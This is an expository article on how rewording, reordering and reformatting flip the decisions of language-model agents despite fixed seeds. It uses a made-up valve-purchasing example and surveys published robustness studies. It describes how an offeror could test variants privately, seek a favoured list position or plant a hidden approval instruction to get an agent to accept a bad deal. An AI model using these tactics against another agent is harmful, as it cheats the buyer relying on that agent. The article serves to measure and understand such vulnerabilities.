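# Sensitivity to wording and format as a source of effective randomness in language models

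## How a model with a fixed seed can still be asked again

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of text, that continues the text it receives. It can approve refunds, screen job applications or choose between suppliers when built into software that acts on its answers. Those answers depend on both what the text says and its surface form (the wording, order, spacing, punctuation and layout). A model that rejects an offer in one layout may accept the same offer in another. This sensitivity matters most when the party that writes the text (the offeror) gains from a particular answer, as when a supplier submits a bid or a borrower fills in an application.

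Engineers can configure a model so that the same text always produces the same answer. Even then, someone whose offer the model has refused may still be able to get a different answer, because of how the model arrives at one.

### From text to answer

Before a language model processes text, a component called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary that typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A token may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a stretch of blank space. Two texts that look almost the same can therefore become different sequences of tokens, and an extra line break may be enough to change the sequence.

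From this sequence the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. A formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which the operator sets. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through a toy case in which a customer-support agent has four possible next tokens, which stand for looking up the order, escalating the case, asking a question and denying the request. Their scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. With the scores unchanged, lowering the temperature to 0.5 increases the first probability to 0.869, and raising it to 2 reduces that probability to 0.453.

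The software then picks a token, commonly by sampling or greedy decoding. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the toy agent would deny the request in about one run out of fifty. The resulting variation between answers to an identical input is sampling randomness. The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that turns a starting value, the seed, into a long series of numbers that look random. The same seed gives the same series. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it needs no draw. Operators usually request it by setting the temperature to zero, which the software treats as a special case because the formula would otherwise divide by zero. With either method, the software appends the chosen token to the text, the model scores the next position, and these steps repeat until the answer is complete. In an agent, other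 software then reads the answer as an action, such as "accept" or "reject".

Hydari and Iqbal show by induction that two copies of a model must produce the same answer if they have the same weights, tokenizer, decoding code, input and random-number state, and if their arithmetic returns equal scores for equal inputs. The first token matches, so the input for the second token matches, and so on to the end. A model that meets these conditions is deterministic. Greedy decoding removes the need to match the random numbers, but the arithmetic must still return equal scores for equal inputs, and commercial services often fail to meet this condition.

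### Why temperature zero often fails to fix the answer

Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. For example, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ returns 0, but it returns 0.1 if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ before adding 0.1. Scoring a token involves many additions, and their order can change from one run to the next.

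The output can change with traffic because a provider processes requests from many customers together in a batch, and the low-level routines that do the arithmetic (kernels) split up their sums differently for batches of different sizes. Horace He and colleagues identified this as the main cause in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a Thinking Machines Lab post from September 2025. They pointed out that the kernels in a typical language model return the same numbers when given the same batch, and do not depend on the order in which parallel processors finish, which was an older explanation. But a customer has no control over which other requests are in the batch. The differences in the scores are tiny and matter only when two tokens are almost tied for first place, but once one token changes, the model generates everything after it from a different text.

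Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 responses gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

A model's text can change between runs without changing its decision. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) measured the two separately in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*. They ran five models ten times each on eight multiple-choice tasks, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed. On some tasks, a model's accuracy differed by as much as 15 percent between its best and worst runs. On an easy task with two possible answers, GPT-4o (with a few solved examples in the prompt) chose the same answer in all ten runs for 99.6 percent of the questions,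 although its text was identical for only 46 percent. On college mathematics, it chose the same answer every time for only half of the questions. These models are now several generations old, so the figures are not a guide to current systems. The contrast between tasks still suggests that a buyer cannot infer the stability of one kind of decision from the stability of another.

Thinking Machines Lab fixed the problem by rewriting the kernels to add in the same order whatever the size of the batch, a property called batch invariance. All 1,000 answers then came out identical. The new kernels were slower, and in a test on a smaller model, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode, built on this work, for SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. *LLM-42*,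 by Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), reports that vLLM, another such program, adopted the approach too. They also found that when one request that required determinism joined ten that did not, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and output fell by 56 percent. They suggest that this slowdown may explain why operators have largely kept deterministic inference for debugging and verification.

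Newer methods reduce the overhead of deterministic inference. Gond and colleagues let the model generate at full speed, then recheck the tokens in batches of a fixed shape and discard any that don't match. Only requests that need determinism require this extra computation. *CoRun* (2026) instead controls the shape of each batch, and reports 15 to 324 percent more output than batch-invariant inference with the same guarantee.

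Prefix caching, like batching, can change the output of a model with a fixed seed. To save work, servers commonly store their intermediate results for the opening part of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this with greedy decoding, a fixed seed and one request at a time. With caching off, a second run of the same eighty multi-step tasks reproduced the first exactly in all ten configurations, including the probability of every token. With caching on, the second run differed from the first on 9 to 78 percent of the tasks, depending on the configuration. The output was still predictable given the contents of the cache, but those contents depend on earlier requests, and customers cannot specify them.

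Batch-invariant inference has removed the instability where an operator switches it on and also controls the cache. Services on default settings remain unstable, and Hydari and Iqbal note that some commercial interfaces that accept a seed offer only best-effort reproducibility. An offeror using such a service may not even need to reword anything, since sending the same text again sometimes changes the result when the decision is close. A buyer that runs its own model can prevent this completely, but an offeror can still reword the text and try again.

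### The resampling argument

In an invented example, a manufacturer uses a purchasing agent built on a language model. To make the agent's output repeatable, the manufacturer uses greedy decoding, a fixed seed, batch-invariant kernels and a cache that starts empty for each request. A supplier sends a letter, written in ordinary paragraphs, offering 10,000 valves at $46 each when comparable valves sell for $40. When the agent must answer, the model gives "reject" a probability of 0.54 and "accept" a probability of 0.46, so greedy decoding returns "reject".

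The supplier sends the letter again and receives the same refusal, as it would however many times it sent the same text. Then it puts the terms into a table, numbers the clauses and moves the delivery date above the price, without changing any figure or obligation. For this version, the probabilities are 0.48 for "reject" and 0.52 for "accept". The agent accepts, and the manufacturer pays $60,000 more than it needed to.

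The reasoning behind the example has five steps:

1. A deterministic model gives an identical answer to an identical text.
2. A variant, meaning a version of the offer with a different surface form and the same meaning, is a different sequence of tokens. To the model it is a new input.
3. Determinism ties together the answers to identical inputs only. It places no condition on the answers to two different inputs, even if every competent reader would take them to mean the same thing, so the answer to a variant may differ.
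4. The offeror controls the wording, and after a refusal can write another variant.
5. The offeror can therefore draw again, although the seed never changes.

Steps 1 and 2 are hard to dispute, given the definitions. In step 3, the answer *may* differ, but whether it does depends on the particular model and offer. If the agent would refuse the valves in every layout, the supplier gains nothing by trying more layouts. Step 4 depends on the buyer's procedure. A rule of one bid per supplier blocks a second submission, but it does little against a supplier with access to the same model, who can test variants in private and submit only the one that worked.

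The word "draw" fits even though nothing random happens inside the agent, which always refuses the letter and accepts the table. A pseudo-random number generator also follows a fixed rule, and its output passes for chance because its users cannot tell in advance what a given seed will produce. Similarly, the supplier cannot tell which layouts the agent will accept until it tries them. The wording is in effect a second seed, which the supplier can choose.

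Effective randomness is the spread of a model's decisions over variants of one offer when everything else, including the seed, is fixed. Suppose the supplier could prepare 200 versions of the valve contract and the agent would accept 60 of them. If the supplier picks one at random, it has a 30 percent chance of acceptance, just as if the agent had decided by lottery. Trying more versions raises the chance that at least one is accepted. If the agent would accept all 200 or none of them, the effective randomness over that set is zero. The figure depends on the set of variants as well as the offer, so a set that varies only the punctuation could give a different figure for the same contract and model.

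Sampling randomness appears when an observer changes the seed and keeps the text fixed, while effective randomness appears when the observer changes the text and keeps the seed fixed. Removing sampling randomness does not remove effective randomness, and in the valve example greedy decoding increases the difference between layouts. An agent that sampled at a temperature of 1 would accept the letter 46 percent of the time and the table 52 percent of the time, whereas under greedy decoding it would never accept the letter and always accept the table.

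### Variants, changed offers and persuasion

Not every successful resubmission is evidence of effective randomness. If the supplier cuts the price to $41 and the agent accepts, the offer has changed, and a sensible buyer might well change its answer. If the supplier keeps the price but adds that its valves last twice as long as a competitor's, it is persuading the agent with a new reason. That reason may be bad or false, but the agent now has different information. An instruction to approve the contract, hidden in the document, is also added content, even though it is unrelated to valves.

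Two texts can be treated as variants of the same offer if a careful human buyer who read both would agree that they contain the same terms and facts. Reordering clauses, replacing a paragraph with a table, and changing "shall deliver" to "will deliver" all pass this test. Some cases are less clear. "$46 per valve" and "$460,000 for the lot" are arithmetically equivalent, but the second is harder to compare with a $40 valve. Putting the warranty in bold adds no facts, but it shows what the supplier wants the reader to notice. Anyone measuring effective randomness has to decide beforehand whether such cases count as variants, because an overly broad definition will count the effects of ordinary salesmanship as noise and make the agent look more erratic than it is.

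The resampling argument shows that a supplier can get a second draw, but a manufacturer deciding whether to let the agent sign contracts also needs to know how much the supplier could gain from it. Much depends on the decision margin, which is how strongly the model favours one decision on average across the variants. An agent that leans only slightly against the valves at $46 may refuse them at $80 in every possible layout, in which case the manufacturer is exposed only on offers near the agent's threshold. But a change of layout might also shift the model's probabilities enough for badly overpriced contracts to get through. Only measurement can show which of these describes current models, how often a variant reverses a decision, and how much a supplier can overcharge in this way.

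## Why rewording can flip a decision

Putting the valve offer into a table raised the probability of "accept" from 0.46 to 0.52. This small shift led to a contract because greedy decoding always picks the most probable answer. A rewording flips a decision when it moves the model's scores past the threshold between answers. How often this happens depends on how far different wordings move the scores and how close the offer starts to that threshold.

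### How surface form reaches the scores

A language model receives only a sequence of tokens, and has to compute from them that "shall deliver" and "will deliver" create the same obligation. The model first converts each token into a list of numbers that reflects both the token and its position in the text. A stack of layers then updates the list at every position, using only that position and the ones before it. The list at the last position is called the hidden state, and after the final layer it determines the scores for the next token.

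Small edits can change this calculation in several ways. A misspelling can split a familiar word into unusual fragments, and an extra line shifts the position of all the text after it. If the supplier moves the delivery date above the price, the numbers the model computes for the price start to depend on the date.

An option's position in a list can affect whether a model picks it. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), most models that had to pick from 160 candidates picked too often from the front of the list. This still happened when the researchers reversed the index numbers, so the cause was mainly position. *DiSCo* (2026) found a similar effect for background facts. It gave models four options and a fact about each, and varied the order of the facts independently of the order of the options. GPT-5.4 Nano picked the option whose fact came first in 42 percent of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5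 did so in 28 percent, compared with 25 percent expected by chance.

Models can also favour particular option letters. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) reported in *Utility Engineering* that, on close choices, GPT-4o leaned towards answering "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards "B". Option A always came first in their prompts, so this result doesn't show whether the models favoured the letter or the position. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested the two separately on 30 models, using choices between sooner and later rewards. Swapping the order of the options reversed many answers in several model families when the time horizon was one to five years. Changing the letters from a and b to x and y had some effect in that range, but little effect on most models outside it.

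Finally, certain words and styles often appear with certain answers in the training text. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment with logically equivalent math comparison problems that used the word "more", "less" or "equal". The models' answers shifted towards the word in the question. Layout may work the same way. If tidy tables often precede approvals in the training text, a table could raise the score of "accept" regardless of its figures.

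### Why the model does not cancel the difference

Training could remove these effects if it taught the model to represent all versions of an offer alike. In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) trained an image classifier that did something similar. Each layer, up to the last stage, moved its representations of pictures in the same class closer together. They then tested whether language models do the same with prompts that share a meaning.

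Their analysis treats the model as a function from a hidden state h to the log probability of a next token y. Take two prompts with the same meaning, whose hidden states at some layer are h₀ and h₁. A first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a curve by its tangent, gives

log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

where g is the gradient, a list of how strongly the log probability responds to each number in h₀. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then puts a ceiling on the difference:

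|log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

The double bars stand for length. If either factor were close to zero, the two prompts would have to give nearly the same probability. Liu and Chu measured both factors in eleven small models, using 12 prompt templates and 500 questions from each of several datasets. In Llama3.2-3B, the gradient shrank from layer to layer, but the distance between the two hidden states grew from almost nothing to about 70. This growth outweighed the shrinking gradient, so the ceiling rose through the layers, as it did in the other models.

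A high upper bound allows a large difference but does not cause one. The tangent approximation is also least reliable when the two hidden states are far apart, as they are in the later layers. Liu and Chu provide better evidence from an intervention. They ran the model on one prompt, replaced its hidden state at a chosen layer with the state from the other prompt, and let the model finish. Before the intervention, the log probability of the correct answer in Qwen1.5-4B differed between the two prompts by 2.49 on average, a factor of about 12 in probability. Replacing the state a quarter of the way through the layers reduced the difference to 1.66, and replacing it three quarters of the way through reduced it to 0.73.

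Copying one prompt's state into the other was bound to bring the answers closer, so the experiment shows where the model carries the difference but not why the difference remains after training. Liu and Chu suggest that the model learns each wording separately and fits some better than others. None of their models had more than 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so the measurements may not hold for much larger commercial systems.

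They also found that, in most cases, typing errors moved the hidden state further than stray spaces, capitals and punctuation did, and that these moved it further than synonyms. Their explanation is that a typing error disrupts how the text is split into tokens, while a paraphrase that swaps a few words leaves most tokens intact. An edit that a human buyer would barely notice can therefore affect the model more than a careful rewrite.

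In nine of the eleven models, the template around a question accounted for more of the variation in the next token's score than the question itself. A buyer's decision depends only on the gap between the scores of "accept" and "reject", so a layout that raises both scores equally does not change the decision.

### The margin model

For a choice between two answers, softmax ties that gap directly to the probabilities. At a temperature of 1,

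log( p(accept) / p(reject) ) = z(accept) − z(reject)

The left-hand side is the log-odds of acceptance, which is zero when the answers are equally likely and positive when acceptance is more likely. The valve letter had log-odds of −0.16 and the table had 0.08, so the new layout added 0.24.

Now write the log-odds for any one variant as m + e. The decision margin m is the average over all variants, and e is how far this variant lies from the average. The standard deviation of e is the wording noise, s. Under greedy decoding the agent accepts when m + e is positive, which means when e is greater than −m. If e follows a normal distribution, the share of variants that the agent accepts is

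P(e > −m) = 1 − Φ(−m/s) = Φ(m/s)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The table gives this share for offers that the agent refuses on average.

| Decision margin m | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| −0.5 | 16% | 31% | 40% |
| −1 | 2.3% | 16% | 31% |
| −2 | 0.003% | 2.3% | 16% |
| −3 | below 0.001% | 0.1% | 7% |

The chance that the agent accepts a random variant depends only on the ratio of the margin m to the wording noise s. With s = 1, a supplier whose offer has a margin of −1 needs about six random variants, on average, to find one that the agent accepts. At a margin of −3, it needs about 740. Doubling s reduces that 740 to about 15, so a buyer cannot judge its exposure from the margin alone.

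The same quantities give the flip rate, the probability that two randomly chosen variants of one offer receive different decisions. If the agent accepts a share q of the variants, the flip rate is 2q(1 − q). With s = 1, it is 50 percent at a margin of zero, 27 percent at −1 and 0.3 percent at −3. A flip rate averaged over many offers therefore depends heavily on how many of them had margins near zero.

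The model simplifies in ways that could matter. It assumes the wording noise is the same for every offer, although a supplier can rearrange more in a long contract than in a one-line quotation. It also fits best when the decision is the first token of the answer. An agent that writes out its reasoning first may reason differently for each variant, and the log-odds at the final word then depend on the argument it happened to write.

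### Wording noise as a temperature

The normal distribution is a convenient assumption, and a slightly different one makes the link with sampling exact. Suppose that e follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped like the normal but has heavier tails. If its scale is b, the share of accepting variants is

1 / (1 + exp(−m/b))

For a model with log-odds m, softmax at temperature T gives a probability of acceptance of

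1 / (1 + exp(−m/T))

These formulas are the same, so choosing a random variant for a greedy agent gives the same chance of acceptance as sending one average variant to an agent that samples at temperature b. The standard deviation of a logistic distribution is about 1.81 times its scale, so wording noise with a standard deviation of 1 acts like a temperature of about 0.55.

The choice of distribution makes little difference near the threshold. With s = 1 and a margin of −1, the chance of acceptance is 14 percent in the logistic version and 16 percent in the normal version. At a margin of −3, it is 0.4 percent in the logistic version and 0.1 percent in the normal. The relative difference is largest for the offers that the agent should refuse most firmly, but a buyer would have to test hundreds of variants to see any of those offers accepted.

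Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024), in *Just rephrase it!*, found the same link while trying to estimate a commercial model's confidence in an answer when its provider hides the probabilities. Their method gives the model about ten rephrasings of a question under greedy decoding and uses the share of the most common answer as the confidence. They proved that, for two possible answers, if the noise from rephrasing is logistic with a scale of 1, this share equals the probability the model assigns to the answer internally, which is the formula above with b = 1.

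A second result covers models that also sample. The scales of the two kinds of noise combine approximately as

b(total) = √( b(sampling)² + b(wording)² )

Suppose both scales are 1 and the margin is −1. The supplier's chance of acceptance is then about 33 percent per attempt. Greedy decoding removes the sampling term, but the chance falls only to 27 percent.

There is little evidence for the logistic assumption. Yang and colleagues plotted the noise for only one combination of model, question set and rephrasing method, where it looked roughly logistic, and they acknowledge that its scale is generally unknown. Their main experiments support a weaker claim, that stability under rephrasing carries about as much information as the model's internal probabilities. On one set of science questions, a right answer from the model Mistral-7B was more stable than a wrong one in about 85 percent of comparisons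 and had a higher internal probability in 74 percent.

Some of the rephrasings also changed the question. The tested models wrote the rephrasings themselves, and one model turned a plain question about digestion into one about which organ had "the most significant logic-based influence". Mistral-7B's accuracy on the same science questions fell from 74 to 60 percent when the rephrasings added context. The measured noise therefore includes some changes of meaning, and probably overstates the noise from rephrasings that keep the meaning the same.

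### Whether order effects express indifference

The margin model implies that most flips happen on close calls, and published results fit this. The survey on reward modelling reports that the order of two answers influences a judging model most when the answers are similar in quality. In *Maya a1* (2026), Gemma4-31b classified items with about 97 to 99 percent accuracy, and reordering the options changed its answer on at most 2.4 percent of items.

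Mazeika and colleagues argue that order effects reflect a model's indifference between the options. They asked models to choose between two outcomes and answer only "A" or "B". A model with no preference still has to give a letter, and on their account it defaults to the same letter in either order. When offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever came first. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000.

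To test the idea, they fitted a statistical model that assigns each outcome a utility, a number for how highly the language model ranks it, with normal noise around it. The predicted chance of choosing x over y is

Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where μ is the mean utility and σ² its variance. This is the margin model again, with the difference in mean utility as m. They fitted it once to the raw answers and once after averaging each pair over both orders, so that "always A" counted as a 50–50 split. Averaging gave better predictions of choices that they had held back, across a wide range of models.

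The improvement is consistent with indifference, but also with a worse problem, a bias that adds a fixed amount to the first option's log-odds whatever the model's preference. Averaging over both orders would largely cancel that bias, which would also improve the fit. Order effects that come from indifference should fade as soon as the model has a reason to choose, whereas a fixed bias would override every preference smaller than the bias. The car example can't distinguish the two explanations, because a large enough change in price would also outweigh a fixed bias.

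The example also doesn't show that little money is at stake. GPT-4o appeared indifferent over a range that could have been as wide as $9,000, and a purchasing agent with such a range can still cost its owner most of that amount. In some settings, order also decides a worryingly large share of cases. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that order decided between 8 and 84 percent of comparisons between texts, depending on the run, with a median of 40 percent. Either those models were indifferent remarkably often, or order was overriding some of their preferences.

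Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, found evidence of the second. They asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B to choose between colours for a child's room and between job applicants' résumés. The options came in four tiers of quality, and the researchers showed each pair in both orders. They call a preference robust if the model chooses the same option in both orders at temperature zero. The preference is fragile if the model's choice changes with the order at temperature zero, but it chooses one option more often across both orders at temperature 1. If it chooses neither option more often, the model is indifferent.

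Their toy example shows how a fragile preference arises. Option a has a utility of 5, option b has 5.1, and coming first adds 0.2. At temperature zero the first option always wins, so option b loses half the time although the model ranks it higher. With random noise of up to 0.4 in either direction, option a wins 62.5 percent of the time when it comes first and option b wins 87.5 percent, so the preference for b becomes visible.

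The experiment tested twelve combinations of model and colour tier. At temperature zero, order decided the choice in all twelve, with the models picking the option in the same position at least 98 percent of the time. At temperature 1, with 600 comparisons per combination, eight of the twelve showed a statistically significant preference for one colour. In one pair of résumés, the model chose one résumé 1.5 times as often as the other. Order had been overriding real preferences in these cases, so indifference alone cannot explain its effect.

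It is harder to say how strong those preferences were. Yin and colleagues describe the differences for colours as small, and they had picked pairs in which neither option won consistently, so the study could not show order overriding a strong preference. But a strong order effect can make a preference look smaller than it is at temperature 1. GPT-4o-mini chose the first of its two best colours 98 percent of the time at that temperature, which is a push of 3.9 in log-odds toward the first option. With a push that large, a colour preferred by 1 in log-odds would be chosen only 52 percent of the time, averaged over both orders.

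Flips cluster on close calls, but options that are nearly tied for the model may still have real differences in quality or price. A buyer could measure how large the price difference can be by raising the price of one offer in small steps and noting when its position in the list stops affecting the model's choice.

### Random and systematic effects

So far e has stood for everything that varies with the wording. Part of it may be systematic, meaning the same change of surface form pushes many decisions in the same direction. The rest is random in that nobody could predict it without trying the variant. An offeror can learn the systematic part and use it on the first attempt.

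Suppose the valve offer has a margin of −1. Listing it first adds 0.8 to the log-odds and listing it second subtracts 0.8, while other features of the wording add normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.6. The total wording noise, s, is √(0.8² + 0.6²) = 1. A supplier that picks an order and a wording at random succeeds about 19 percent of the time. A supplier that knows to list its offer first succeeds 37 percent of the time, although s is the same in both cases.

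Researchers can estimate the systematic part by giving it its own term in a statistical model. *DIAL* (2026) does this for language models that judge pairs of answers. When answer i is shown before answer j, it models the log-odds that the judge picks i as u(i) − u(j) + b, where u is the judge's score for an answer and b is a constant for that judge. A positive b favours the first answer and a negative b the second. Researchers must vary the order independently of the answers, because otherwise b could reflect better answers having come first.

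In some models the systematic part dominates. *BayesJudge* (2026) had models compare summaries in both orders. Swapping the summaries changed Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict in 908 comparisons. In 794 of these the model picked the later summary both times, and in one it picked the earlier summary both times. An offeror that can arrange to come last hardly needs to experiment with such a judge. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its verdict in only 142 comparisons, and these were more mixed, with 68 favouring the later summary and 38 the earlier.

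A model with low average position bias can still flip often. In *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026), GPT-5.6-Terra scored only 0.07 on a scale of position bias from 0 to 1, yet swapping the options changed its choice in 18.8 percent of pairs. This could happen if flips in opposite directions offset each other. Someone presenting the options would then learn little about which order to use, but could still benefit from trying repeatedly. Averaging over several models can hide even a strong bias in one of them, especially if another has the opposite bias. *CCD-Bench* (2025) pooled 17 models and called their position effects negligible, although for some groups of answers the first of ten positions received over 15 percent of the choices.

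A model's preference for options in a certain position on one task may not hold on another. *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?* (2024) found that the position preferences of three older models seemed stable across datasets in different languages. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) found that a newer judging model's preference varied between studies. The model repeated its choice in 98.6 percent of identical requests, but swapping the order of the options changed about 9 percent of its choices in each of two studies. The changes favoured the second option in one study and were almost balanced in the other, while the developer had reported a lean towards the first option.

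Which position a model favours can also depend on how good the options are. Yin and colleagues found that models tended to pick the first of two strong options and the second of two weak ones. GPT-4o-mini chose the first résumé every time in the best tier and the second every time in the weakest, even at a temperature of 1. Claude 4 Sonnet, a larger model, showed the same reversal with colours. A supplier would need to know how the agent rates the competing bids to know which position to seek.

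## How much rewording changes answers in published tests

Most published tests of rewording use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Researchers change the wording or format of the questions and report how much a model's accuracy changes. A buyer instead needs to know how many individual decisions change, and that number can be very different from the change in accuracy.

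### Why a fall in accuracy is not a flip rate

A model can get the same score in two layouts even if many of its answers change. Suppose it answers 80 of 100 questions correctly in each. If it missed the same 20 questions both times, no answer changed between right and wrong. If it missed none of the same questions, 40 answers did.

If accuracy instead falls from 80 to 74, at least 6 answers have changed, and as many as 46 may have. A fall in accuracy therefore sets only a lower limit on the flip rate. It also does not count answers that move from one wrong option to another.

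An offeror also can't tell from a change in accuracy which way a rewording would shift a model's decisions. A rewording that makes a model worse at chemistry questions might push its decisions about valves towards acceptance, towards refusal, or in no consistent direction.

Some published figures give the gap between the best and worst of many wordings, while others give a typical change. The gap grows with the number of wordings tried, so it is closer to what a supplier could achieve by trying many wordings. Studies also differ in which part of the text they change. Many reword the instructions around a question but not the question itself. In a purchase, the buyer writes the instructions and the supplier writes the offer, so tests that reword the question are the better guide to what a supplier could do.

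### Early results and a dispute about scoring

The largest published effects come from formatting. Sclar and colleagues (2023) built FormatSpread, a program that tries plausible formats for the same task, varying capitals, spaces and separators, and reports the gap in accuracy between the best and the worst. For LLaMA-2-13B, a small open model from Meta, the gap reached 76 percentage points. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, still cite this figure as evidence of instability, but it is the most extreme result from many combinations of task and format, and the model is three years old.

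In other early work, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) reordered the options in multiple-choice questions and found that accuracy depended on the order. Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) paraphrased task instructions and found that this could change how models ranked. Cao and colleagues (2024) had a language model paraphrase the queries. According to *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), Cao and colleagues argued that a model's score on its worst wording is more informative than its average score.

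Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, objected that much of the reported spread came from the scoring. Researchers had often used log-likelihood scoring, which counts the most probable listed option as the model's answer without generating a reply, even if the model would have started its reply with some other word. Another common method searches the reply for an answer in one expected form and marks everything else wrong. With either method, a new layout can lower a model's score even if its written answer would still be correct.

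To test this, the researchers gave seven models questions from six benchmarks in 12 templates. The templates varied the instructions, the labels on the options and the way the model should reply. All models used greedy decoding. The researchers used another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to check whether each reply matched the correct answer, and compared the results with those of a conventional scoring method where one existed.

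On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 under log-likelihood scoring ranged from 25 to 90 percent depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Having a model judge the answers instead cut the standard deviation to half a point. It also raised the average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92. On a set of mathematics problems, where the conventional method already recognised equivalent ways of writing an answer, the two methods agreed closely and both gave stable rankings.

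This is good evidence that the early figures exaggerated how often formatting changed a model's answer. But in the same study, individual answers still changed between right and wrong when average accuracy stayed steady. For 50 questions from each benchmark, human annotators checked one model's answers under all 12 templates. On ARC-Challenge, where Gemma-2's accuracy had barely moved, its answer was right in some templates and wrong in others for 14 percent of the questions. The figure was 48 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and 27 percent across all six benchmarks.

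Hua and colleagues take these figures as a sign that templates have minimal impact. That is reasonable when comparing models by their average scores, but someone who can try all 12 templates could change nearly half of the outcomes on the hardest questions. Two randomly chosen templates disagree much less often. The study's agreement statistics imply a rate of about 4 percent on ARC-Challenge and at most 16 percent on GPQA Diamond.

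### Typing errors, spacing and paraphrase in newer models

The models in that study were small or are now old, and its templates left the questions themselves unchanged. Romanou and colleagues changed the questions too, and tested models that included two leading commercial ones from 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, each model wrote a reply with its chosen letter inside a tag. This avoids log-likelihood scoring, although a reply without the tag would presumably still count as wrong.

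They made four kinds of change:

- **Word-level changes** introduce typing errors, delete short common words such as "of", add spaces, or split and merge words.
- **Padding** puts quotation marks, spaces or blank lines before and after the prompt.
- **Paraphrase** uses GPT-4o to replace words, restructure sentences or rewrite freely.
- **Augmentation** adds material such as a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanation, so these versions are not variants.

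The researchers checked whether the riskiest word-level changes had altered the questions. GPT-5 compared 2,400 pairs of original and changed questions and found that 99.8 percent kept all the information needed to reach the same answer. The five failures involved critical words or symbols. Splitting the phrase "greater than", for instance, can alter the logic of a question. Three human experts labelled a smaller sample, and their labels matched GPT-5's in 94 percent of cases. For paraphrases, about 98 percent of human annotators' ratings were in the top two of five grades.

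The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each change added or removed, averaged over the six benchmarks.

| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| *Accuracy with no change* | *78.6%* | *74.0%* |
| Typing errors | −4.3 | −9.3 |
| Short common words deleted | −4.6 | −8.3 |
| Runs of extra spaces | −6.5 | −4.5 |
| Spaces around punctuation | −0.2 | −3.7 |
| Words merged | −1.9 | −3.8 |
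| Words split | −1.9 | −3.6 |
| Quotation marks around the prompt | −1.9 | −0.8 |
| Spaces around the prompt | +1.5 | +0.8 |
| Blank lines around the prompt | +1.0 | −0.1 |
| Paraphrase: different words | −0.1 | −4.8 |
| Paraphrase: different sentence structure | −0.4 | −5.7 |
| Paraphrase: free | +0.1 | −4.6 |

Padding had little effect on either commercial model but hurt some small open models far more. Quotation marks alone lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 16 points, and by 27 points when the prompt also included solved examples. The large formatting effects found in 2023 may therefore persist in small models that buyers run cheaply on their own computers, even if they have largely disappeared from the leading commercial models.

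Typing errors and deleted words still lowered both models' scores by several points, which broadly fits what Liu and Chu measured inside small models. But the test's default setting gave each word a 50 percent chance of being picked for a typing error, and few supplier contracts would contain that many errors. A few errors would probably lower scores less, since accuracy in two large open models fell more or less steadily as the researchers added errors.

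The results for paraphrase are harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.5 lost almost nothing, while GPT-5 lost about 5 points. But GPT-5 also lost at least 3.5 points with every word-level change and every augmentation, however slight, so the losses may reflect something those runs had in common rather than the particular wording. Romanou and colleagues also warn that paraphrases written by a language model may be easier for other models to handle, because their wording is more standard. A supplier who rewrites an offer by hand might therefore produce larger effects.

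On one benchmark, applying two changes in sequence reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy by up to about 45 percent, far more than any single change did. The order of the changes also mattered. The researchers did not test combined changes on the commercial models, so it is unclear how much a supplier would gain by using them against a stronger agent.

### How much of the variation comes from wording

Romanou and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in whether answers were right came from wording rather than from differences in question difficulty. Wording accounted for about half of it in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones.

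This share can be converted into an approximate flip rate, because the flip rate for a two-valued outcome is twice the variance within a question. For a model as accurate as Claude Opus 4.5, a share of one quarter means that the model gets one of two random versions of a question right and the other wrong in roughly 8 or 9 percent of cases. That is higher than any of this model's falls in accuracy in the table, as expected if many flips cancel out in the average.

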